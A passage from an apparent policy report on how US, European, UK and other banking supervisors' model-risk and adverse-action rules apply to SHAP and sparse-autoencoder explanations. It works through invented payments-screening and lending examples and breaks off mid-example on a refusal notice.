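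Examiners' grounds for criticising banks may be narrowing. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, issued in August. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

However, banks may treat guidance as binding whatever its label. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking questions under SR 26-2.

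### A payments model within scope

Suppose a bank trains a neural network to score payments from 0 to 100 for suspicion, based on the amount, the destination country and the messages customers attach. Investigators review every payment that scores above 80. All figures for this network are invented. The network doesn't write text or carry out tasks on its own, so it is neither generative nor *agentic*, and SR 26-2 applies. Because the bank built the network, it can record the internal activity, but it would have to train its own autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on a model such as GPT-2 or Gemma fits only that model's activity.

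#### Conceptual soundness

A payment with the message "Rent, 14 Cuba Street" scores 88. SHAP attributes 35 of those points to the word "Cuba", relative to a reference population of ordinary messages. This identifies the word that mattered, but not how the network represented it.

The autoencoder has a feature labelled "countries under sanctions" that is strongly active on the message, while one labelled "street addresses" is not. When the validator switches off the first feature, the score falls to 50. The network may therefore be mistaking an address for a country.

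To check this, the validator writes 200 pairs of messages. The two messages in each pair differ only in the street name. One street is named after a sanctioned country and the other after a tree. If the messages with the country's name consistently score higher, the network has a flaw that the bank should fix, even if the feature's label was wrong.

An attentive validator might have guessed all this from SHAP, because "Cuba" next to "Street" is a strong hint. Sparse features would add more when the meaning comes from several words together. For example, some customers attach a long, oddly detailed excuse to a payment. SHAP might divide the score among 20 harmless words, while one feature for unprompted justification could capture the pattern, if the autoencoder had learned one.

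Neither method can show whether the bank trained the network on the right data. The training labels may come from past investigators, who recorded what they found suspicious and may have looked harder at payments to some countries. A perfectly faithful explanation would then describe a network that had learned the investigators' habits. To discover this, the validator has to study how the bank collected the labels. The validator also has to ask the developers why they chose this design over a simpler one.

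Benchmarking helps here and also protects against false discoveries. As in the study of Mamba's selective gate, the validator should compare the sparse features with those of an untrained network and with a simple model, perhaps a logistic regression on word counts. If the simple model catches as many suspicious payments as the neural network, the bank may not need the network or an explanation of it.

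#### Outcomes analysis

Suppose investigators reviewed 1,000 alerts from the network and confirmed 60 as suspicious. The validator sorts the alerts by whether a feature labelled "charitable donations" was active.

| Alerts | Number | Confirmed as suspicious | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations feature active | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Donations feature inactive | 800 | 58 | 7.25% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

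The bank seems to be investigating many harmless donations. It could adjust the network to free investigators for better leads, after checking that the change would not hide the few bad cases.

The validator could do a similar analysis with SHAP by grouping the alerts by the input variable that contributed most, and might find, say, that few alerts driven by the destination country led to further action. A keyword search for "donation" would take less work than either method. The feature is worth using only if it also detects donations described in wordings or languages that the validator didn't think of.

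The feature may also miss some donations, as even well-labelled features did in tests by Tian and colleagues. The missed donations would then be among the other 800 alerts, and the bank would underestimate how many harmless donations it investigates.

SHAP and sparse features can't help a bank measure how many suspicious payments the network misses, because they describe how the network scores a payment and contain no information about whether the customer was laundering money. The bank learns that only about payments it investigates. If one in 10,000 unflagged payments is suspicious, a random sample of 5,000 would contain half a case on average. The bank needs a much larger sample, or cases that came to light in some other way, such as through a police inquiry.

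#### Monitoring

A validator can plot the average activity of each important feature every month. If a feature for cryptocurrency exchanges becomes more active, the customers' business is probably changing, and the validator will know this months before investigators have closed enough cases to measure accuracy. A rise in the autoencoder's error might also mean that customers have begun to write messages unlike those in its training data.

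Average SHAP contributions can provide a similar warning, for instance if the destination country comes to account for more of the typical score. The monthly series can also continue after the bank retrains the network, because "destination country" still means the same thing. But retraining may change the network's internal directions, and the bank would then have to train and label a new autoencoder. It could not assume that a new feature measures the same thing as the old feature with the same label.

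A new laundering method may use ordinary words, such as "invoice 204", so both kinds of chart could stay flat while the network misses more and more cases. Sparse features may be particularly weak here, because autoencoders lost more useful information on unfamiliar prompts in Google DeepMind's tests.

#### Documentation

The agencies say little about documentation. They note that it supports continuity and helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. They also describe the model inventory, a central list of a bank's models, as common practice.

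To let someone else repeat a SHAP analysis, a bank would record the reference population, the version of the method and the number of samples. A feature-level explanation would need a longer record, including the layer, the training text, the autoencoder's size and seed, the share of activity the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and the tests used to support each label.

The autoencoder may also count as a model, since it is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates. The bank would then have to validate the autoencoder as well as the model it helps explain. If a language model writes the feature labels, as is usual, validating a model that the guidance covers depends partly on generative AI, which the guidance excludes.

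Neither kind of explanation records the bank's own decisions. A later reader of the file will want to know who approved the network, what they knew about the Cuba Street problem, and why they thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Would a second validator reach the same findings?

Suppose the first validator's report relies on five sparse features, and a second validator trains a new autoencoder with a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a GPT-2 feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs on average. If the five features are typical and reappear independently, the chance that all five reappear is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%. Paulo and Belrose found a 30% overlap on Llama using a stricter definition of a match, which would reduce the chance to about one in 400.

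This probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features had little effect on the model's output, so features that move a payment's score should recur more often than average. The second autoencoder might also represent the same concept in another form, such as separate features for Cuba and Iran instead of a single feature for sanctioned countries. Still, nobody has measured this on a payments model, and the second validator should not expect to find the same list of features.

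The finding about street names is much easier to confirm. A network of this kind gives the same message the same score every time, so anyone who runs the 200 pairs of messages will get the same result, with or without an autoencoder. But the second validator might not think to run them, because a different set of features could lead to a different flaw and leave this one undiscovered.

Experienced human reviewers also differ in what they notice, and such variation alone is no reason to reject a method of discovery. Because of this variation, however, the validation report should present the test on edited messages as the evidence and mention the features only as the reason for running it.

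Two validators using SHAP could also disagree, even with the same reference population, because its rankings for neural networks can vary between samples. Larger samples should reduce that disagreement. Reducing it is harder with autoencoders, because the bank would have to train several and keep the features that recur.

SR 26-2 does not require two validators to get identical results. A bank that wants its findings to withstand effective challenge will have to set its own standard for how much validators' results may differ.

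### The generative AI exclusion

In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

Researchers developed and tested sparse-feature methods mostly on GPT-2, Gemma, Llama, Pythia and Claude, all of which generate text. Most of the financial experiments, including those at Barclays, also used generative models. The guidance covers scorecards and boosted trees, but sparse-feature methods do not work on them. That leaves neural networks that only score or classify, such as the payments model. Interpretability researchers have studied these networks much less than generative ones.

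The agencies also do not define "generative", so it is unclear which models the exclusion covers. A bank could download Gemma, replace the last step so that the model produces a suspicion score instead of words, and train it on payments. This model would be out of scope if "generative" describes what a model was built to do, but SR 26-2 would apply if the word describes what the model does now. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, in which Gemma could answer only A or B, is just as hard to classify.

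A cautious bank would validate such a model as if it were in scope, because a wrongly blocked payment or refused mortgage does the same harm either way. Whether the guidance legally covers the model matters little, because non-compliance alone brings no criticism.

Banks still have to manage the models that the guidance excludes. The same footnote says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks even if regulators think the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. The American Banker article on unanswered questions acknowledges that SR 11-7 was a bad fit for language models but warns that removing it without a replacement is dangerous.

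*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, quotes the OCC's spring 2026 report on risks to banks. The OCC wrote that banks "may consider expanding" their use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions. It also listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, along with the difficulty of validating it while industry approaches are still evolving.

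A bank that follows this suggestion and uses a language model in lending has no US model risk guidance to check its explanations against. It can choose to apply the principles of SR 26-2, and a feature-level explanation may then be useful evidence. But nobody can say whether the explanation is sufficient, because the agencies have not said what it would need to show.

In the April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's list of 2026 bulletins, which runs to November 13, contains no such request. An agency can publish a request without a bulletin, but the OCC issued bulletins for other calls for comment that year, so the request had probably not appeared by then.

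### What examiners may ask about

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations without waiting for new guidance.

On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI uses ranging from credit decisions to customer service, and announced it in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities, and cites a recent executive order for the term. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already deals with other AI. The framework is therefore the closest thing national banks have to a text on the models that SR 26-2 left out in April.

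According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework allows a bank to consider explainability when it classifies the risk of a use, along with factors such as customer impact and whether the decision can be reversed. The law firm also reports the OCC's view that AI's complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules. Some model risk principles "may be instructive", but a bank may have to adapt them to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating.

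Under this approach, poor explainability is a reason for stronger controls, such as having a person review each output, but does not by itself rule out a model. Good explainability does little to reduce the need for controls if the model can do a lot of damage. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By that reasoning, a bank could explain the circuits in its lending model very well and still need strict controls, because the model can refuse people credit.

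The framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC calls it a resource for examiners and says banks need not assess themselves by it. The OCC also plans to update it regularly as the technology and supervisors' understanding change. Updating an examiner's aid is easier than updating a standard that banks have already spent money to meet. The OCC also says its approach is technology-neutral, so banks must act safely and lawfully whatever tools they use. Banks will probably study the framework anyway because, as Morrison Foerster points out, it shows what examiners may consider.

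State regulators acted earlier. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the state regulators' umbrella group published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Many of these are small banks, which are the least likely to have anyone who can train an autoencoder. SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so the state questions may more directly influence how small banks document their AI.

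### Models that the bank rents

All of this assumes that the bank has access to its model's internals. A bank that rents a closed model doesn't, so it can't use linear probes, sparse features or circuit tracing.

In SR 26-2, the agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but say the principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The agencies do not explain how a bank can understand the design of a model it isn't allowed to inspect. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't formally cover most rented language models.

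The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, had already raised the lack of regulatory clarity in a comment to the federal government that discussed AI governance, including for AI bought from outside suppliers. Proposed guidance on how banks should manage suppliers in general may provide some clarity. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced the proposal in September, and the agencies extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

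#### Open-weight models

A bank can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Its validators can then record the model's internal activity, intervene on it, and keep an exact copy of the model so that next year's validator examines the same one. Published autoencoders for some open-weight models, such as Gemma, save much of the cost of training one. If the bank trains the model further on its own files, it has to check that the autoencoder still fits.

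Developers of open-weight models often release the parameters without the training data, so a bank using one may still know little about the development data, which SR 26-2 includes in a sound understanding of a vendor model. The bank may also have to accept a less capable model than the one it could rent. It can't use an open-weight model such as Gemma to explain a closed one, because there is no reason to expect Gemma's features to describe a different company's model.

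#### Explanations from the vendor

A vendor could keep its model closed and send a list of active features with each output, but the bank would have to trust the vendor's labels, its choice of which features to report, and its figure for how much of the output those features explain. The vendor has a commercial interest in making the list reassuring. Hiding a sparse feature would also be easier than manipulating SHAP, because the vendor could leave it off the list.

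SR 26-2 allows a better arrangement, because it accepts validation of vendor products by "internal or outside parties". An independent expert could work inside the vendor's systems under a confidentiality agreement, train a separate autoencoder, and run interventions on test cases that the bank supplies. Several banks could share the cost. Each bank would still have to test its own use of the model, since the effect of a lending prompt depends heavily on its wording. The vendor would also have to agree to the arrangement, and a small bank has little bargaining power.

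#### Tests of behaviour alone

Anyone who can use a model can test how it behaves. A validator can submit pairs of loan files that differ in one detail, repeat each several times because the answers vary, and compare the results. These tests measure what affects customers and require no labels or autoencoder.

Their main limit is coverage. If a validator tries 300 randomly chosen payments, an error rate of 1% would still produce no errors about 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A validator who finds no errors can therefore be reasonably confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 errors a day at a bank that handles a million payments daily. Rare triggers are hard to find this way, and the results may no longer hold once the vendor updates the model.

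In principle, examining a model's internals could reveal a trigger that testing missed. The Bank of England study offers some support for this, although it found the race direction without using sparse features. But a search for instructions that make a model discriminate, like the one in that study, can rely on the model's answers alone, so a bank could also run one on a closed model.

Banks that rent closed models should therefore put most of their effort into behavioural tests, run over a wide range of prompts and repeated after every update, and use a vendor's explanations only for ideas about what to test. The case for open weights is stronger when a model heavily influences decisions about customers. With open weights, the bank can run the same tests, inspect the model's internals when it fails one, and be sure that the model will not change in the meantime.

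## Supervisors outside the US: the ECB, the UK and the BIS proposals

Neither the European Central Bank (ECB) nor the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority requires banks to use SHAP, sparse features or any other particular method. The ECB describes in more detail what an explanation should contain, and its description fits SHAP better than sparse-feature explanations. The ECB's guidance also applies only to models that set banks' capital requirements, where language models are rare. The UK guidance covers many more kinds of model and leaves the form of the explanation open, so sparse-feature explanations could more easily satisfy it.

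### The ECB's guide to internal models

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which absorbs losses, and riskier loans require more of it. A bank can measure that risk with standard weights or, if its supervisor agrees, with its own *internal models*. According to an ECB press release (2025), the banks it supervises directly used internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposures in June 2024. Credit accounted for about 83% of all their risk-weighted exposures, so internal credit models determined roughly half of the total. A model that underestimates defaults lets a bank hold less capital until the losses arrive, so supervisors have reason to distrust a model that nobody can explain.

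On July 28, 2025, the ECB published a revised guide to internal models with its first section on machine learning. The ECB's aim is that such models are "adequately explainable" and that "their performance justifies their complexity". *The evolving European credit risk regulatory landscape after CRR3* (Cornaglia, 2026), a presentation by a regulatory specialist at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes this as the first time the ECB had accepted that internal models might use machine learning. The ECB updated the guide in June 2026. *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that the update removed material on an unrelated topic and kept the expectations on machine learning.

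The binding text behind these expectations is the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, although Cornaglia calls the expectations themselves binding in the slides. In its FAQ, the ECB (2025) presents the guide as its understanding of that regulation and says it takes each bank's circumstances into account when applying it. The guide still has more practical force than the US guidance, SR 26-2, because a bank can't use an internal model to calculate its capital requirements without the ECB's approval.

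#### What the ECB expects of explanations

Another consultancy, iason, gives the most detailed summary of the new section in *Argo* (2025). The ECB treats models as machine learning if they have many parameters, behave in a highly non-linear way or need a lot of data. This includes boosted trees and neural networks but not traditional scorecards. The ECB applies its expectations in proportion to a model's complexity and to the part machine learning plays in it.

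If complex relationships make a model hard to explain, the bank should use tools that, in iason's paraphrase, "quantify the contribution of individual risk drivers globally and locally", meaning across the portfolio and for a single borrower. It should record how it evaluated the tools, what their limits are and which audiences they suit. The explanations should be robust, accurate and useful to the people who oversee the model.

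Validators should use these tools to find out when the model doesn't work, why its performance has declined, and why its estimates differ from actual losses. They should also review the tools at least once a year. Management Solutions adds that the documentation should cover explanation tools that are themselves models.

Besides developers, iason lists validators, internal auditors, users, senior managers, the board and the risk committee among those who need enough knowledge of machine learning to carry out their duties. Staff who override a model's rating should understand its risk drivers and consult suitable explanation tools first.

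A bank's own staff may soon have to make the first judgement on whether an explanation is adequate. The ECB generally treats a first move from traditional methods to machine learning as a material model change. From October 1, 2026, banks can apply material changes to credit risk models shortly after they submit a complete application, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026). The bank's internal control function must first confirm that the changed model complies with the rules. If a first use of machine learning qualifies for this route, the bank could be using the model to calculate its capital requirements before the ECB has finished reviewing how the bank explains it.

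#### SHAP and sparse features under the guide

A risk driver in a credit model is normally a fact about the borrower or the loan, such as income or deposit size. SHAP's contributions, which a bank can average over a portfolio, are therefore the kind of result the ECB asks for, but the bank must still show that they are accurate and robust.

A sparse feature is an intermediate step between the input data and the model's estimate. Suppose a neural network estimates default risk from loan files, and a feature labelled "irregular income" raises the estimate for one borrower. To report a risk driver's contribution, the bank would have to work out which facts in the file activated the feature and how much of the increase came from each. The bank could try to do this for a single file with an attribution graph. It would then need a way to combine the results for thousands of files, many of which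 might not have a satisfactory graph.

The yearly review would also be demanding. The ECB expects a model's documentation to include the random seeds and, where relevant, the order of the training data, so that the model can be reproduced. A bank could easily keep the same records for an autoencoder, but it would still have to train others with different seeds to show that the autoencoder's explanations are robust.

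*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) argues that adding SHAP to a black-box model does not automatically meet the European Banking Authority's expectations for capital models, because with many input variables and interactions the results are still hard for model owners and supervisors to follow. The paper proposes a simpler model with fewer variables. The objection would apply even more strongly to an autoencoder with 16,000 features.

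Neither method can show that a model's performance justifies its complexity, because that depends on which simpler model it is compared with. In the FinRegLab study, the best tree model's lead over the logistic regression was at least roughly double its lead over the more interpretable models that some companies submitted. A bank that compares its neural network only with a basic scorecard will make the network's complexity look easier to justify than it is.

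### The UK's wider definition of a model

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect on May 17, 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and designated investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It covers every model these firms use, including models from vendors. Other firms may follow it voluntarily.

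The authority defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output. The input and output can both be qualitative. The definition has no exception for generative AI, and a language model that reads a loan file and drafts a memo seems to fit it. The British guidance could therefore cover a system that the US guidance does not.

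The Prudential Regulation Authority expects model risk to be higher for complex models that are hard to explain in non-technical terms, or whose output is hard to anticipate from the input. Unstructured data and results that are hard to reproduce also add to the risk. A language model used in lending could have all four problems, and the bank would then have to validate it more rigorously and more often than a simple model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that rules of this kind make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

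A feature-level explanation might help with the first two problems. "The model reacted to missed payments" is a non-technical statement that a loan officer can understand, if the label is right. A bank could also test whether explanations make the output easier to anticipate, by showing staff explanations of past decisions and asking them to predict the model's answer on 200 new files. As an invented example, if staff got 140 right without explanations, 150 after reading SHAP results and 170 after reading sparse features, the bank would have a reason to prefer sparse features for that model. The test would cost little and would compare the two methods on something the authority cares about. Feature-level explanations would not help with reproducibility, because explaining a model does not stop its answers from varying.

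A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, found that SHAP and other measures of input importance were the most widely used explanation methods in Britain. Half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

#### Stricter wording elsewhere

Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, went further in the 2023 draft of its guideline E-23. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, in the draft, OSFI expected validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand a model, and required that an AI model be explainable in terms of how it arrived at an outcome. That sounds more like a requirement to explain the internal mechanism than to list important inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that banks may not be able to meet a strict reading of it for deep neural networks. OSFI published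 the final guideline in September 2025, effective May 2027, so a bank should check the final wording before relying on the draft.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says firms must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Taken literally, this rule would exclude almost any third-party language model. Sparse features would not change that, because they explain a model only in part. Japan's regulator is less strict and accepts that validation may have to rely on the best available information.

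In a 2024 review that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, Singapore's regulator observed a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative AI. The regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025.

### What the BIS institute's paper asks of an explanation

The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that works with supervisors to put standards into practice, published *Managing explanations* by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues in September 2025. The views are theirs, not those of the BIS or the committees that set international banking standards, so no bank has to follow the paper. It matters because it openly considers what supervisors should do if good explanations are unavailable.

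The paper argues that the standard for a good explanation should depend on the audience and on how much harm a wrong output could do. It contains no checklist, but it lists five weaknesses of existing methods that a better method would have to avoid. The table lists these alongside what researchers have found about sparse features.

| Weakness of existing methods | Evidence on sparse features |
|---|---|
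| The explanation may not match the model's actual decision | Interventions can test a claimed cause, but part of the model's activity is unexplained |
| A small change to the input can produce a very different explanation | Some features with good labels stayed inactive on at least half of a set of similar texts |
| The explanation may not hold for a wider population | A feature that detected "living room" in English did not respond to the French phrase |
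| No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | Label scores and interventions each test only part of an explanation |
| A plausible explanation may mislead | A feature whose label described scientific authors actually detected Italian places |

Sparse features have a real advantage only in the first row, and only if the bank runs the interventions. On the other points, their problems are similar to SHAP's.

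Pérez-Cruz and colleagues direct most of their criticisms at SHAP and LIME. They cite research in which both methods misrepresented the underlying model, and evidence that methods that alter the inputs and observe the output, as these two do, tend to be less stable than methods based on the model's gradients. They consider counterfactuals useful for customers and make no separate case against them. Because a single method may not be informative enough for a complex model, they suggest that supervisors could require several.

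International insurance supervisors come closer to naming a preferred tool. In a July 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, they suggest that an insurer could make the use of a complex AI system conditional on tools "such as Shapley values or LIME". They give these tools as examples, recognise their limits, and also suggest using a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are inadequate. Still, unlike sparse features, Shapley values, the method underlying SHAP, are named in a supervisory text.

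The BIS institute's paper mentions circuits in a box on language models, where Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that Anthropic's attribution graphs offer "a glimpse" into Claude 3.5 Haiku and partially trace the steps from a prompt to a response. They do not include the graphs in their list of methods for banks or recommend them to supervisors. They are more sceptical of a model's written reasoning, which they warn may look like human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its answer. They also point out that firms may never learn how the developers trained the model or on what data. An account of the model's circuits would not reveal those details.

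Supervisors would also need to be able to judge such evidence. The paper calls for authorities to train their staff, and notes that even interpretable models can be hard to understand. The BIS Innovation Hub's Project Noor aims to develop tools that supervisors can use to examine banks' AI models.

### Trading explainability for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues first propose that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a range of very different scenarios, which is close to the ECB's position. They then go further, proposing that supervisors could allow a model that falls somewhat short of their explainability standards if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models.

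The bank would have to accept safeguards in return. These could include closer monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight. They could also include frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model's results are stable and repeatable. Automatic *circuit breakers* could stop the model in extreme conditions, and the bank might have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a relevant flaw appeared.

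For capital models, the authors suggest tighter limits. Supervisors could allow hard-to-explain models only for some types of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter *output floor*. Under the international Basel III standards, the floor prevents a bank's risk-weighted exposures from falling below 72.5% of the amount under the standard approach, once the rule applies in full. Suppose the standard approach gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million. The bank would have to use €72.5 million. With a stricter floor of 85%, it would have to use €85 million and would keep only €15 million of the €40 million reduction. (The real floor applies to the bank's total, so the effect on one portfolio is less direct.)

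The floor limits the damage from a wrong model, even if nobody understands the model. It also weakens the bank's incentive to build a complex model to save capital. But it doesn't help a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan because of the same model, or identify the loans for which the model's estimates are wrong.

The argument for the trade is that banning complex models could leave banks with worse estimates of risk. But it is hard to prove that a model is better in bad years, when capital has to cover losses, because a bank's data may include only one or two recessions. A network might have learned that recent refinancing is a sign of safety because house prices rose throughout the training period. It would then perform well in most tests and fail when prices fell. A validator might notice this from a sparse feature if the information was in text, or from SHAP if refinancing was an input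 variable. The validator could then test the model on files from an earlier downturn, or on edited files.

The proposal also applies only if the shortfall in explainability is limited, and the paper gives no way to measure the shortfall. Intervening on a representative sample of decisions would give better evidence of its size than measuring the share of a network's activity that an autoencoder reproduces.

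The ECB's two conditions are less flexible. A model should be adequately explainable, and its performance should justify its complexity, so good performance does not excuse a poor explanation. But "adequately" leaves room for judgement, and the ECB could accept less explanation for a model with a small role. *SHARC* takes the stricter view that regulators' transparency requirements are a barrier to using some machine learning models, however well they predict.

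### Whether capital models raise the question at all

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. This was not necessarily a language model, and none of the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops used generative AI even for credit scoring. The ECB is looking at generative AI separately, and its supervisory priorities include workshops with selected banks to learn how they use it, according to Cornaglia. For now, most explanations that supervisors see in credit risk probably concern models without the internal activity that sparse-feature methods need.

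A language model could be used indirectly, to turn text into an input for another model. In its 2025 issue, iason describes a study of peer-to-peer lending in which BERT, an older language model, produced a risk score from borrowers' descriptions of their loan requests. Adding the score to a boosted-tree model improved its predictions. Management Solutions reports that the ECB's expectations cover unstructured data such as text, social media and video, so they allow for this kind of input.

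If a bank built a capital model this way, SHAP might show that the text score added three percentage points to a borrower's estimated default risk, but the validator would still not know what in the text had raised the estimate. BERT's sparse features might point to a cause, such as a mention of medical bills, which the validator could check by editing the text.

But the bank also has to give the ECB an economic rationale for its input variables, and it is hard to give a good one for the language model's score. The bank could instead have the language model extract a few facts chosen by credit experts, such as the purpose of the loan, and use those as inputs. Validators could check the extracted facts against the original text, and the bank could use SHAP to calculate the contribution of each.

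## US adverse-action notices: can a sparse feature be a reason for refusal?

A US lender that refuses an applicant must tell her what actually counted against her. A feature labelled "irregular income" can help the lender find such a reason, but the lender has to check what the feature responds to and connect it to a fact in her file. The lender cannot do this for the part of the model's output that no feature explains. Giving reasons is much easier if the language model only extracts facts and a scorecard makes the decision.

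### What a refusal notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lending discrimination based on race, religion, national origin, sex, age and several other traits. Since 1976, it has also entitled applicants who are refused credit to the reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes Congress's purposes for this requirement, which were to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions and to help applicants learn where their credit falls short.

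Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the act, covers notices. Once a lender has a complete application, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. It can give the reasons then or explain how to get them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the central requirement that the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

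The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this section, contains most of the detail that matters for a model. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what a factor such as the age of a car has to do with credit. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. There is no fixed number of reasons, although more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

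When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person reviewed. If a lender scores applicants first and then has a person review them, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant's score fell in a gray band and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. These comments also affect language models that only draft memos. An officer who reads only the memo has reviewed the memo's version of the record, so a mistake in the memo can end up in the refusal letter.

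The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) has a separate requirement for lenders that use a credit score and base a refusal at least partly on a credit report. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), their notices must generally include the score, the range of possible scores, the date and the provider. They must also list the key factors that lowered the score, in order of their effect on it. The limit is four factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The comments on ECOA notices don't require reasons to be listed in any such order.

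Meeting the FCRA duty does not satisfy ECOA. An applicant is entitled to know both what lowered her credit score and why the lender refused her, and the two can differ. For example, high card balances may have lowered her score, while something in her bank statements led to a refusal under the lender's own model.

### Why the duty outlived the guidance

Two CFPB circulars explained how the ECOA duty applied to complex models. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender can't excuse a bad notice on the grounds that its technology is too complicated to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague reasons. According to the circular, if a model refuses someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason is probably a violation, even if the lender treats the profession as a sign of future earnings. A lender that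 cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably also need to say more than "purchasing history", and might have to name the type of shop.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau's publication log, *Recent updates*, listed no replacement in early December 2026.

The withdrawal didn't change lenders' duty to give applicants reasons, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B rather than the circulars. Only Congress can change ECOA, and Regulation B remains in force along with its official comments. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB called such documents general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB (2025) likewise described guidance as non-binding and regulations as the proper source of general legal duties.

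Much of the 2023 circular also repeated older rules. For example, an appendix to Regulation B (reproduced by CustomsMobile) bars a lender from ticking the closest reason on a sample form if that isn't the reason it used. Under the same appendix, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". Only the bureau's opinion on harder cases, such as professions and shopping habits, disappeared in 2025. A court could still reach the same conclusions from the regulation, but a lender now has more room to dispute them.

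The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change its rules on refusal notices. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, covers unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a second rule in May removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report to the government about small-business loans. That rule did not change what lenders must tell applicants.

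Enforcement has become lighter. The CFPB says in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) that it is cutting examinations by at least half and concentrating on intentional discrimination with identified victims. It is still checking notices under both acts in its work on "debanking", the unjustified denial of banking services. State attorneys general and bank regulators can also enforce the law, and refused applicants have brought lawsuits.

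### Turning "irregular income" into a sentence

In the earlier loan file, the margin in favour of "decline" was 2.0. "Irregular income" contributed 1.2, "overdrafts" 0.5 and "polite tone" −0.1, while 0.4 remained unexplained. Suppose the applicant is a self-employed decorator whose bank statements show deposits of between $900 and $5,200 a month. The lender considers writing "Your income is irregular" as a reason for refusal.

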